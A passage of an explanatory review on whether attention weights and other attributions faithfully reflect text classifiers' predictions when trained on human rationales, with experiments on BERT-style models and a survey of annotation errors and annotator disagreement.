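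They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on the original data. An attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among its top k:

precision at k = (planted tokens in the top k) / k

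If someone planted a token in our sentence and attention ranked it last of the six, precision at 1 would be 0.

The planted-shortcut tests covered gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME, but not attention. Some popular versions of these methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, but one that earlier researchers had considered too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. These results are a reason to check an attribution method on planted shortcuts before using it to judge attention. Passing such a check shows only that the method can find a token that determines the label by itself, which ordinary words rarely do.

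Herrewijnen and colleagues reversed their punctuation shortcut ("!" for positive reviews, "?" for negative ones) at test time. They planted it in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of 500 training reviews and tested each model on reviews with the same pattern, on unchanged reviews, and on reviews with the pattern flipped. A simple measure of reliance on the shortcut is

score on the same pattern − score on the flipped pattern

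Suppose our model gives "I hate this awful movie?" a 0.97 probability of being negative, but only 0.30 when we replace the "?" with "!". The punctuation then has a large effect on the prediction, and an attention weight of only 0.02 on the punctuation mark would not reflect that effect. The test also avoids broken sentences because it swaps one common punctuation mark for another.

A good score on flipped reviews shows that the model no longer follows the punctuation, though it might still use another shortcut that nobody planted. The score doesn't test attention, so researchers also need to compare the attention on the punctuation with the effect of flipping it.

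### The dispute over ordinary attention

The best-known experiments on faithfulness tested attention trained without human rationales. Jain and Wallace used BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and so mix information between words before applying attention. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.30 on long film reviews, 0.34 on short ones and 0.05 to 0.14 on newsgroup posts. They acknowledged that unimportant words add noise to τ. But gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, even though the same noise should affect that comparison too.

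Mixing between words seems to be a large part of why attention correlates weakly with gradients. In a simpler network, where each vector held information about only one word, the correlation on long film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) later found that attention tracked the importance of a network's intermediate vectors better than that of the input words.

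Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Shuffling nearly equal weights can't change much, so the informative cases are texts where a few words have most of the weight. Even in those cases, the prediction often barely changed.

They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on a few words. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where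 a few words probably determine the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the search, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text and a trained network might never produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) first fixed all attention weights to be equal. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there and the dataset couldn't show whether attention reflects the prediction. On diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Across eight networks that differed only in their random seeds, attention was stable on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes. *On Model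 Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data, so the result of a comparison based on one training run may be due to the seed.

For the third test, they gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. For the fourth, they trained a new BiLSTM to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away, with the loss

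L = (difference in predictions) − λ × (KL divergence between the attention weights)

They then gave its weights to the simple network too. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
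| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, and in three of the four datasets the altered weights contain much less. But useful weights aren't necessarily faithful, because weights copied from good human rationales would probably also help the simple network, whatever the BiLSTM had relied on.

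In classification, training can change a network's attention greatly while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. On long film reviews, the attention of one network trained to imitate the original's predictions diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum. Its predictions differed by only 0.022, and its F1 score was 0.905 against the original's 0.902. This doesn't prove that the original's attention was unfaithful, since the imitator is a different network and may work differently. The result may also be limited to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the method failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

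## How attention can match human labels without driving the prediction

In Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation experiment, training moved a network's attention far from the original network's but left the predictions almost unchanged. Training on human rationales could likewise move attention onto the words people marked while barely changing the predictions, even if the marks are perfect. We need to know how faithful attention is when the marks are good before we blame noisy or scarce marks for unfaithful attention.

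### Two routes around the supervised weights

Suppose again that "movie" is a shortcut for the negative label, and that an annotator has correctly marked "hate" in "I hate this movie". A two-layer transformer can match this mark and still predict from "movie". In the first layer, the position of "hate" takes 80 per cent of its new vector from "movie" and 20 per cent from itself, while the other positions keep their own vectors. In the second layer, the classification token weights the four positions 0.04, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03.

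An alignment loss on the second layer is almost satisfied, with a KL divergence of only 0.11. To see how much of each original word reaches the classification token, we multiply the weights along each path and add the paths together:

"hate": 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

"movie": 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.75

A heat map of the top layer would put 90 per cent of the attention on "hate", but "movie" supplies 75 per cent of the mixture because the vector at the position of "hate" already contains mostly information from "movie". BERT-base has eleven layers below the top one where such mixing can happen.

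The other route is the classification token's previous vector, which each layer adds to the new mixture. If that vector already holds evidence of −3 from "movie" and the top layer's mixture contributes −0.2, the total is −3.2. The supervised weights affect only the −0.2, so training can move all the top-layer attention to "hate" with almost no effect on the classification loss.

Neither route needs a training objective that rewards concealment. Changing one layer's weights may simply be the easiest way to lower the alignment loss.

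### Comparing supervised and unsupervised attributions

Ferreira and colleagues looked for this mismatch in BigBird-RoBERTa, a BERT variant that can read long texts. They trained it on 6,920 sentences from film reviews and supervised the classification token's attention in the top layer, averaged over the heads, using mean absolute error. They ran each setting with 15 random seeds.

The marked words came from applying a heuristic to a collection of people's sentiment ratings for individual phrases. These rationales are broad, covering 46 per cent of the tokens according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, which uses the same heuristic.

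After training, the researchers measured how well six attribution methods agreed with the marks. The first two are top-layer attention and the input multiplied by its gradient. The third, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all the layers. The fourth, ALTI, also tracks mixing across layers, but takes account of the vectors that the weights multiply. The last two are versions of DecompX, which splits each token's vector into the parts that came from each input word and follows those parts through every component of the encoder. One version stops at the end of the encoder, and the other continues through the classification head to the output. In deletion tests on models trained without rationales, ALTI and both versions of DecompX were the most faithful.

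The table shows each method's average AUC on held-out sentences as a percentage, where 50 is chance. The last two columns come from a stricter form of training, described below.

| Attribution method | No rationales | Attention supervised | Attention constrained | Rollout constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
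| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX without the head | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| DecompX with the head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |

Supervision raised the AUC of top-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6. The AUC of DecompX with the head barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, which suggests that the model relied on the marked words no more than it did without supervision.

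ALTI did rise by 5.5 points, but its calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so some of the rise may come directly from the weights that the loss trained. In a model trained on the alignment loss alone, with no classification loss, ALTI reached 78.2 while both versions of DecompX fell to about 52 or 53.

Two further comparisons support this. When the researchers compared layers, they found that supervision made attributions more plausible only at the top. They also correlated each method's scores before and after supervision, using pairs of unsupervised models with different seeds as a baseline for normal variation. Only the scores of top-layer attention clearly changed. The pattern was similar on 50 business reviews, which the researchers annotated with the help of a language model and then corrected. Attention's score rose from 51.9 to 69.7, while that of DecompX with the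 head went from 59.5 to 59.1.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model is "hacking" the loss. For this model and task, there is strong evidence that supervision barely changed the model's reliance on the marked words, but weaker evidence that it made attention less faithful than before. The original attention ranked the marked words worse than chance, while DecompX ranked them somewhat better than chance, so the original attention was probably also a poor guide to which words the model relied on. They also ran their deletion tests only on models trained without rationales, so their conclusion about supervised models depends on the attribution methods being right.

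The supervised models still classified out-of-domain data slightly better. The F1 score on long film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, with gains of less than one point on three other collections. Part of the improvement came from fewer seeds generalising badly, and the standard deviation on the long reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has started using the marked words, which also limits what we can infer from the accuracy gains that Joshi and colleagues and Stacey and colleagues reported. Among the models Ferreira and colleagues trained, those with more plausible attributions did not do better out of domain.

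### Supervising attention through all the layers

An obvious remedy is to supervise the whole path from the words to the classification token. Attention rollout approximates that path. For each layer l, it averages the table of attention weights A_l with the identity matrix I, which stands for the previous vector that the layer adds back, and then multiplies the results for all L layers:

R = (½A_L + ½I) × … × (½A_1 + ½I)

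In the two-layer example, the classification token's own position has half of the rollout weight. Of the rest, "hate" has 54 per cent and "movie" 39 per cent, compared with 90 and 3 in the top layer alone. Using rollout instead of the top layer therefore raises the KL divergence from the annotator's mark from 0.11 to 0.62. Training on a rollout loss can lower this divergence by reducing how much the position of "hate" attends to "movie" in the first layer, because the gradient passes through the attention weights of every layer. Rollout is a rough approximation, since it ignores the sizes of the vectors and the parts of each layer that do not mix words.

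Adding a rollout loss to the classification loss in the usual way raised the AUC of rollout only from 27.9 to 28.7. The alignment loss stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that training on that loss alone could reach. The researchers had tried λ values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept the one with the lowest classification loss, which favours leaving the rollout weights unchanged. Raising λ as far as 100 lowered the alignment loss but increased the classification loss, more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

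They then used constrained optimisation, with the ceiling on the alignment loss described earlier. Training multiplies the alignment loss by a weight, which it adjusts to penalise exceeding the ceiling. With the ceiling on rollout, every other attribution method also agreed better with the marks. DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the head, and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it. A similarly strict ceiling on top-layer attention raised that attention's agreement with the marks to 87.6 but left DecompX slightly below its starting score. A strict ceiling was therefore not enough on its own, and the loss also had to cover the lower layers.

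This greater reliance on the marked words came with worse classification, as the F1 scores show:

| Test data | No rationales | Attention supervised | Rollout constrained | Input × gradient constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (in-domain) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 75.8 |
| Yelp business reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
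| Amazon film and TV reviews | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

Constraining rollout lowered performance by about 1.5 to 3.3 points. Constraining the gradient-based attribution caused a larger drop out of domain, and only about one in three training runs lowered both losses.

The scores may be lower because words outside the rationale carry real evidence about the label, because the heuristic marked the wrong words, or because restricting how information flows between layers harms a network whichever words are marked. A control with shuffled marks, like the one Stacey and colleagues used, would help separate the last explanation from the others. Training on the rollout loss alone, without any labels, gave DecompX almost the same agreement with the marks (83.3) as the constrained model. The change in reliance therefore seems to come from the constraint, not from the marked words being useful for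 classification.

### Favourable reports from hate speech detection

Other researchers report that supervised attention is faithful, based mostly on deletion tests. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) published the hate speech dataset *HateXplain* and models trained on its rationales. They supervised the classification token's attention in BERT's final layer, then calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the five highest-scoring tokens. They also applied LIME to the same models. Eilertsen and colleagues later supervised a single head in layer 8, a method they call Supervised Rational Attention. The table compares the results on the HateXplain test set. Token F1 measures overlap with human rationales, and lower sufficiency is better.

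| Model | Explanation | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no rationales | Attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, no rationales | LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | Attention | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | LIME | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | Attention | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

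In the BERT model of Mathew and colleagues, supervision made attention worse on both faithfulness scores, while LIME's scores improved. Before supervision, deleting the words chosen by attention or by LIME had about the same effect on the prediction. Afterwards, deleting LIME's words had the larger effect (0.500 against 0.424). We would expect this if the prediction had come to depend more on a few words that the supervised weights did not identify. LIME's advantage in deletion tests doesn't explain why the gap grew, because LIME had the same advantage before supervision. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, since the paper gives no spread across seeds.

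Oddly, attention in this BERT model also agreed less with human rationales after supervision. In a recurrent network, supervision raised agreement from a token F1 of 0.369 to 0.506, but faithfulness scores hardly improved. Comprehensiveness rose only from 0.278 to 0.281, and sufficiency worsened from 0.001 to 0.039.

In their 2026 abstract, Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as "more faithful and human-aligned". The gain in overlap with human labels is large, and sufficiency is better than for any other attention-based explanation of BERT in their comparison. Comprehensiveness is 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 of ordinary BERT attention. These scores suggest that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, but that removing them affects it no more than removing the words ordinary attention highlights.

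Even the better sufficiency score is hard to attribute to supervision. The baseline scores come from Mathew and colleagues, who used the final layer, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues used head 7 of layer 8. Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own model without supervision but don't report its faithfulness, so we can't compare the same head with and without supervision. They also don't report faithfulness for the other supervision strengths, layers and heads they tested.

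The Portuguese results point to a larger gap. Comprehensiveness was 0.454 for supervised attention, with a standard deviation of 0.114 across seeds. It was 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP, both applied to the same pretrained model without attention supervision. The classifiers were trained separately, so the comparison isn't exact. But if the supervised model relies mainly on a few words, as the other classifiers do, its attention misses many of them.

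One of Eilertsen and colleagues' English examples, a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, fits the mixing described above. The supervised head gives the two pieces of the slur 99 per cent of its attention, and the model correctly predicts that the post is harmless. They present this as a sign that attention supervision may help models to take account of context. But the slur alone doesn't make a post harmless, so the model must have used information from the surrounding words, either through the slur's vector after mixing or through other heads. The attention weights don't show which words those were.

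### Whether deletion tests could detect the mismatch

In principle, comprehensiveness can detect both routes around the supervised weights, because deleting a word from the input removes its information from every layer. But a middling score is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a supervised model gives "I hate this movie" a 0.95 probability of being negative, which falls to 0.75 without "hate" and to 0.45 without "movie". Attention on "hate" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.20, well below the 0.50 for "movie". A useful test therefore applies other attribution methods to the same supervised model, as Mathew and colleagues did with LIME but Eilertsen and colleagues did not.

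Hate speech data also makes the mismatch hard to see. Annotators marked about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in an average post, and the three most common content words in the hate speech rationales, mostly slurs, occur in 30 per cent of the hateful posts. Almost any classifier would use such words, so attention that has learned to find slurs will get reasonable deletion scores even if supervision did not change the prediction at all. The scores are more informative where people and the model have reason to rely on different words.

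Muscato and colleagues reimplemented Supervised Rational Attention and another method trained on rationales, then correlated plausibility with faithfulness on HateXplain. A ranking measure of overlap with human rationales had a correlation of −0.28 with graded comprehensiveness and 0.57 with graded sufficiency. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate greater faithfulness, so explanations closer to the human rationales tended to be less faithful on both measures. The correlations don't isolate the effect of supervision, but they give no support for using overlap in place of a faithfulness test.

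*Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) trains a model to retrieve evidence. It supervises the classification token's final-layer attention, averaged over heads, and describes this as promoting faithfulness. But Ferreira and colleagues, who supervised the same weights, found that attention could change without the rest of the model changing.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) give a clearer answer in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by planting shortcuts in images. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The rationale was the exact outline of the clothing, so it contained no annotation noise. They trained a ResNet18 image network and a vision transformer, supervising gradient-based saliency maps rather than attention weights.

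Supervising the maps increased the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, averaged across the settings. On test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. That figure overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the strength of supervision that did best on those images. The more plausible maps also didn't reliably score higher on deletion-based tests of faithfulness. Unlike attention weights, gradients depend on the path to the output, so the mismatch isn't unique to attention.

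The same outlines worked better when Dembinsky and colleagues used them to mask the pictures, so that the networks trained on the clothing alone. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Masking helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, both of which it removes. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

### Letting the prediction see only the selected words

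Some text models apply the same idea to every prediction. A select-then-predict model has two parts. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a mask value m_i of 1 or 0. A predictor then receives only the words with a value of 1:

z = (m_1 x_1, …, m_n x_n)

For "I hate this movie" and the mask (0, 1, 0, 0), the predictor receives "hate" and three blanks. The mask has to apply to the input words before any layer mixes them, because otherwise the vector for "hate" could carry information about "movie". *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) masks the input this way.

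Without human rationales, the two parts learn together from the labels. A text of n words has 2^n possible masks, over eight million for a post of 23 words, so *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that the exact objective is hard to optimise. Researchers usually sample masks instead. They also add penalties to keep the selection short and in continuous phrases:

λ_1 × abs(share of words selected − target share) + λ_2 × Σ abs(m_i − m_{i−1})

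Human rationales can train the selector directly. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) describes the usual loss, which is the classification loss plus the negative log of the probability that the selector gives to each human mark. This resembles attention supervision, except that the loss acts on a mask that controls what the predictor reads.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the term "certification of exclusion" for the resulting guarantee that words outside the selection cannot contribute to the predictor's output. If the selector picks only "hate", replacing "movie" with "film" can't change the prediction unless it also changes the selection. An alignment loss on attention weights does not give this guarantee.

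The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which has access to the whole text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that a powerful enough selector can work out the label and encode it in the words it selects. For example, it could select "I" whenever the text contains "movie" and "this" whenever it contains "film", and the predictor would learn to infer the label from those words. The prediction would then depend on a shortcut that never appears in the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this as a hidden "predict-select-predict" chain and says that training selectors on the end task cannot rule it out.

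Such codes can arise even when the data contains no shortcuts. For example, 100 positive and 100 negative reviews might all contain full stops. If the selector happens to pick the full stop in 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, then 80 per cent of the reviews with a selected full stop are positive. The predictor learns this link, and its success reinforces the selector's pattern of choices. Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review from which a trained selector picked only a full stop.

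They also trained a selector to pick a random tenth of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so these contained little real sentiment. The 95 per cent accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor memorised the fragments more than it learned a reliable code, but training accuracy still guides the selector.

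Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which looks for selections that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of "positive", the attacker can select one in a negative review and reverse the prediction. The predictor then learns to give all labels equal probability for the attacker's selections. The method outperformed recent select-then-predict models on six text datasets.

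*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* trains the selector and predictor separately, so the selector cannot adapt to the predictor. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* suggests a selector with no access to the task. Human rationales make this possible because the selector can learn from them alone. The separation would not be complete, because annotators choose rationales with a label in mind, but training would no longer reward the selector for encoding the label in its selections.

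### Larger language models and vision-language models

There is little evidence on larger language models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* supervised last-layer attention in BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, which have between 110 and 160 million parameters. Supervision raised average F1 on six of 14 versions of the paper's classification tasks for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT. Most of BERT's gains were consistent across runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were. The largest gain highlighted was BERT's 14 per cent relative rise in F1 on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. The paper did not test whether the supervised attention reflected how the models made their predictions.

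The same paper cites work from 2024 that trained the attention of Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model, to meet faithfulness criteria such as sufficiency rather than to agree with human marks. No one appears to have made a comparison like Ferreira and colleagues' for a language model of that size.

Recent work on models that read both images and text uses human gaze, which records where people looked rather than the reasons they gave. *ChartGaze* (2025) trained the attention of models that answer questions about charts to match eye-tracking data. Across several alignment losses, accuracy was higher when attention agreed better with human gaze. This agreement measures plausibility, although the paper calls it "faithful". The paper also blurs or masks the areas people looked at to test how much the model relies on them, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

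*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) found that a model's attention can match human gaze more closely without making the model more accurate. One version of its gaze training produced stronger agreement with people than another (1.04 against 0.84 bits per fixation) but lower accuracy. The researchers then shuffled the gaze records so that each example was paired with gaze from a different one. Agreement with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, while accuracy fell only from 55.9 to 55.8 per cent.

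## Errors and disagreement in human rationales

Attention can be unfaithful even when annotators mark exactly the right words, and most collected rationales don't meet that standard. Annotators make careless errors, leave words out, justify wrong labels, and disagree about what counts as a reason. These problems need different remedies but are often hard to tell apart in the data.

### How each problem changes the marks

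Suppose a negative review contains the sentence "The cast is great but I hate this awful film", and the ideal rationale is "hate" and "awful". The table shows how each problem changes the vector of 0/1 marks.

| Problem | Words marked | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | "hate", "awful" | 0000001010 |
| Extra word | "cast", "hate", "awful" | 0100001010 |
| Missing word | "hate" | 0000001000 |
| Inaccurate boundary | "I hate", "awful" | 0000011010 |
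| Rationale for a wrong label | "great" | 0001000000 |
| Reasonable disagreement | "hate this awful film" | 0000001111 |

Extra words in rationales often come from carelessness. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, paid crowd workers to mark the words that supported a given answer. Some workers marked only the first word, or scattered their marks over punctuation and words like "the". Among workers with an approval rate above 80 per cent on earlier jobs, about 17 per cent of the annotations for one dataset were blank, although the instructions said that blank work would be rejected. Workers with approval rates above 95 per cent left about 1.7 per cent blank, but even they produced some obviously bad annotations. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues required a 95 per cent approval rate and kept only 253 of the 621 workers who took part in a pilot,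 which tested how well they labelled posts but not how well they highlighted them.

In the vector, a boundary error is a run of extra or missing marks beside correct ones. These errors are usually larger in images than in text. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows an annotator's outline that cuts off the edges of some wildflowers and misses another flower entirely. The paper presents a training loss designed to tolerate such errors.

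A wrong label can make every mark wrong even if the annotator does the job properly. If our sentence is mislabelled as positive, an annotator asked which words support the label will correctly mark "great". Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that people readily explain incorrect labels, and gives this as a reason for scepticism about using human explanations as training data.

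The vector doesn't show whether a mark is a mistake. An annotator who highlights "hate this awful film" may have dragged the cursor too far or think the whole phrase expresses the opinion.

### Why omissions are systematic

Gao and colleagues observe that people usually mark only enough of a text to convince someone else. If a text contains both "hate" and "awful", someone justifying the label "negative" can mark only "hate", since "awful" adds little to the argument, though a model may well use both. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* describes a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator marked. Deleting the marked insult lowered the model's probability for its prediction by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there.

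*ERASER* added exhaustive rationales to some of its film reviews and medical articles, because the original rationales were not meant to be complete. The share of text marked rose from 7.5 to 19.1 per cent for the film reviews and from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent for the medical articles. This suggests that the original annotators left more than half of the relevant text unmarked, though the comparison is rough because the exhaustive sets are smaller.

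Adding annotators helps with accidental omissions but not with systematic ones. If three annotators each independently overlook the word "awful" 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote omits it about 10 per cent of the time. If they each leave it out 80 per cent of the time because "hate" is enough to justify the label, the majority vote omits it about 90 per cent of the time.

How much people mark depends largely on the instructions. Tan contrasts Zaidan and colleagues, who asked for the most important words and phrases, with a later group who asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. Chiang and Lee tested the effect of wording with screened workers and 100 short film reviews. Workers marked 36 per cent of the words when asked which ones supported the reviewer's sentiment, 21 per cent when asked which words' removal would make them less confident, and 45 per cent when the instructions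 included examples of long highlighted phrases.

The question about removing words also produced the highest agreement among workers on the film reviews, though not clearly on a set of common-sense questions. Higher agreement therefore doesn't imply more complete rationales. Removing "awful" might not lower anyone's confidence while "hate" remains, so careful workers could all leave "awful" out.

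Annotation instructions can prevent annotators from marking relevant words. In e-SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with human explanations, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence if the first neither implied nor contradicted it. The highlights for these pairs therefore omit any relevant words in the first sentence.

Plausibility scores vary with the instructions given to annotators. Chiang and Lee compared the same model's Integrated Gradients scores with rationales collected under seven sets of instructions, and agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.47.

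### Measuring agreement between annotators

Suppose annotator A marks "hate" and "awful", and annotator B marks "hate this awful film". Token-level F1 compares the words both marked with the total number of marks:

F1 = 2 × (words both marked) / (words A marked + words B marked) = 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67

Cohen's kappa (κ) also counts the words that both left unmarked, and corrects for agreement by chance. A and B agree on eight of the ten words, so their observed agreement is 0.80. A marks 20 per cent of the words and B marks 40 per cent. If they placed those marks at random, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 of the words. Then

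κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55

If the sentence belonged to a 100-word review with no other marks, F1 would still be 0.67 but κ would rise to 0.66. Therefore, κ values for long and short texts are not directly comparable.

The table gives published figures for several datasets. The figures for the two hate speech collections come from Muscato and colleagues, those for SST-2 and CoLA come from *Learning to Explain* (2026), and the rest come from *ERASER*. Krippendorff's alpha (α) also corrects for chance and works with any number of annotators.

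| Dataset | Annotators per text | What the figure compares | κ or α | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English posts) | 3 | Annotators with each other | α = 0.49 | – |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese comments) | 2 | Annotators with each other | α = 0.62 | – |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 3 | Each annotator with the majority | κ = 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews | 2 | Each annotator with the majority | κ = 0.71 | 0.80 |
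| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3 | Each annotator with the majority | κ = 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 2 | New marks with existing ones | κ = 0.73 | 0.75 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 2 | New marks with existing ones | κ = 0.85 | 0.87 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 2 | New marks with existing ones | κ = 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 2 | Checks of a language model's rationales | α = 0.84 | – |
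| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2 | Checks of a language model's rationales | α = 0.64 | – |

Comparing annotators with the majority inflates agreement, because the majority includes each annotator's own marks. If the majority of A and B means the words that both marked, A has an F1 of 1.00 against it and B has 0.67. Their average is 0.83, although they score only 0.67 against each other. Something similar probably happened with the film reviews, where the annotators' recall against the majority was 0.99 and their precision 0.69. The FEVER figure is high, but it comes from only 24 documents, and the annotators chose whole sentences instead of words.

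Agreement is also likely to be higher when annotators start from the same suggestion, as they did for SST-2 and CoLA. *Learning to Explain* attributes the high agreement on SST-2 to words with obvious sentiment, such as "excellent" and "terrible", but the shared suggestions may also have raised it.

Some papers quote an agreement figure of 0.46 for HateXplain, which almost certainly measures agreement on labels rather than on rationales. Mathew and colleagues give the figure while describing how workers labelled the posts, and compare it with other hate speech datasets, most of which have no rationales. *Learning to Explain* lists it as agreement on rationales.

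Agreement on labels does not reliably indicate agreement on rationales. Muscato and colleagues report that HateXplain's annotators agreed slightly less on labels (α = 0.42) than on rationales (0.49), while HateBRXplain's agreed more on labels (0.75) than on rationales (0.62).

### What a highlight can convey

Tan distinguishes evidence, the relevant parts of the text, from how that evidence leads to the label. A highlight supplies only the evidence. *LiTEx* (2025) describes a sentence pair for which two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Any overlap score would count their highlights as perfect agreement. In 61 per cent of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with three explanations of the same label, the three explanations included more than one kind of reasoning.

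Even the evidence annotators give may not be what they relied on. Drawing on psychology, Tan argues that people can often predict something without being able to explain it. Most drivers, for example, know that turning the key starts the car but can't say in detail why. Tan also cites research showing that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, people may cite legitimate qualifications to justify a preference based on race. So when annotators all agree, they may be following a shared convention about what makes a good justification rather than showing how they reached their judgements.

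Tan adds that some labels, such as whether a message became popular, don't come from human judgement. People may be unable to predict these labels, so there is even less reason to trust their rationales. The problem is less severe for sentiment and hate speech, where the label is itself a human judgement.

### When the reason is right but the model needs more

A correct rationale can still be of little use to a particular model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* tested human rationales with four kinds of model on six datasets. It subtracts the usual sufficiency score from 1, so higher values are better.

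Two of its examples have almost the same low sufficiency score for different reasons. In the first, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the sentence with the release date but not the one naming the album, and sufficiency was 0.005. This rationale is incomplete, and marking the album's name would correct it. In the second, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the other. The annotator correctly marked the contradicting words, "sits" and "laying", but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned to predict a contradiction from those two words alone. A low score therefore can't by itself show that an annotator made a mistake.

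In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for logistic regression or random forests. This may be because simple models treat words more or less separately, whereas RoBERTa also uses the surrounding text, which the test removes.

The researchers then trained new RoBERTa models on the marked words alone. On four datasets, these models classified rationales more accurately than models trained on full texts did. On three of the four, they were also more accurate than those full-text models were on full texts. Many rationales therefore contained enough evidence for the label, even if a model trained on full texts couldn't classify from them reliably. The exceptions were short film reviews and personal attacks on Wikipedia, where the rationales were poor by this standard.

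The effect of leaving a word out of a rationale depends on the task. When the researchers deleted random words from the rationales, sufficiency fell slowly for film reviews and personal attacks, whose rationales contain several words that each point to the label, such as "awful" and "hate". It fell quickly for e-SNLI and MultiRC, where the model needs several pieces of evidence together, such as both "sits" and "laying" to recognize a contradiction.

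### When to keep disagreement

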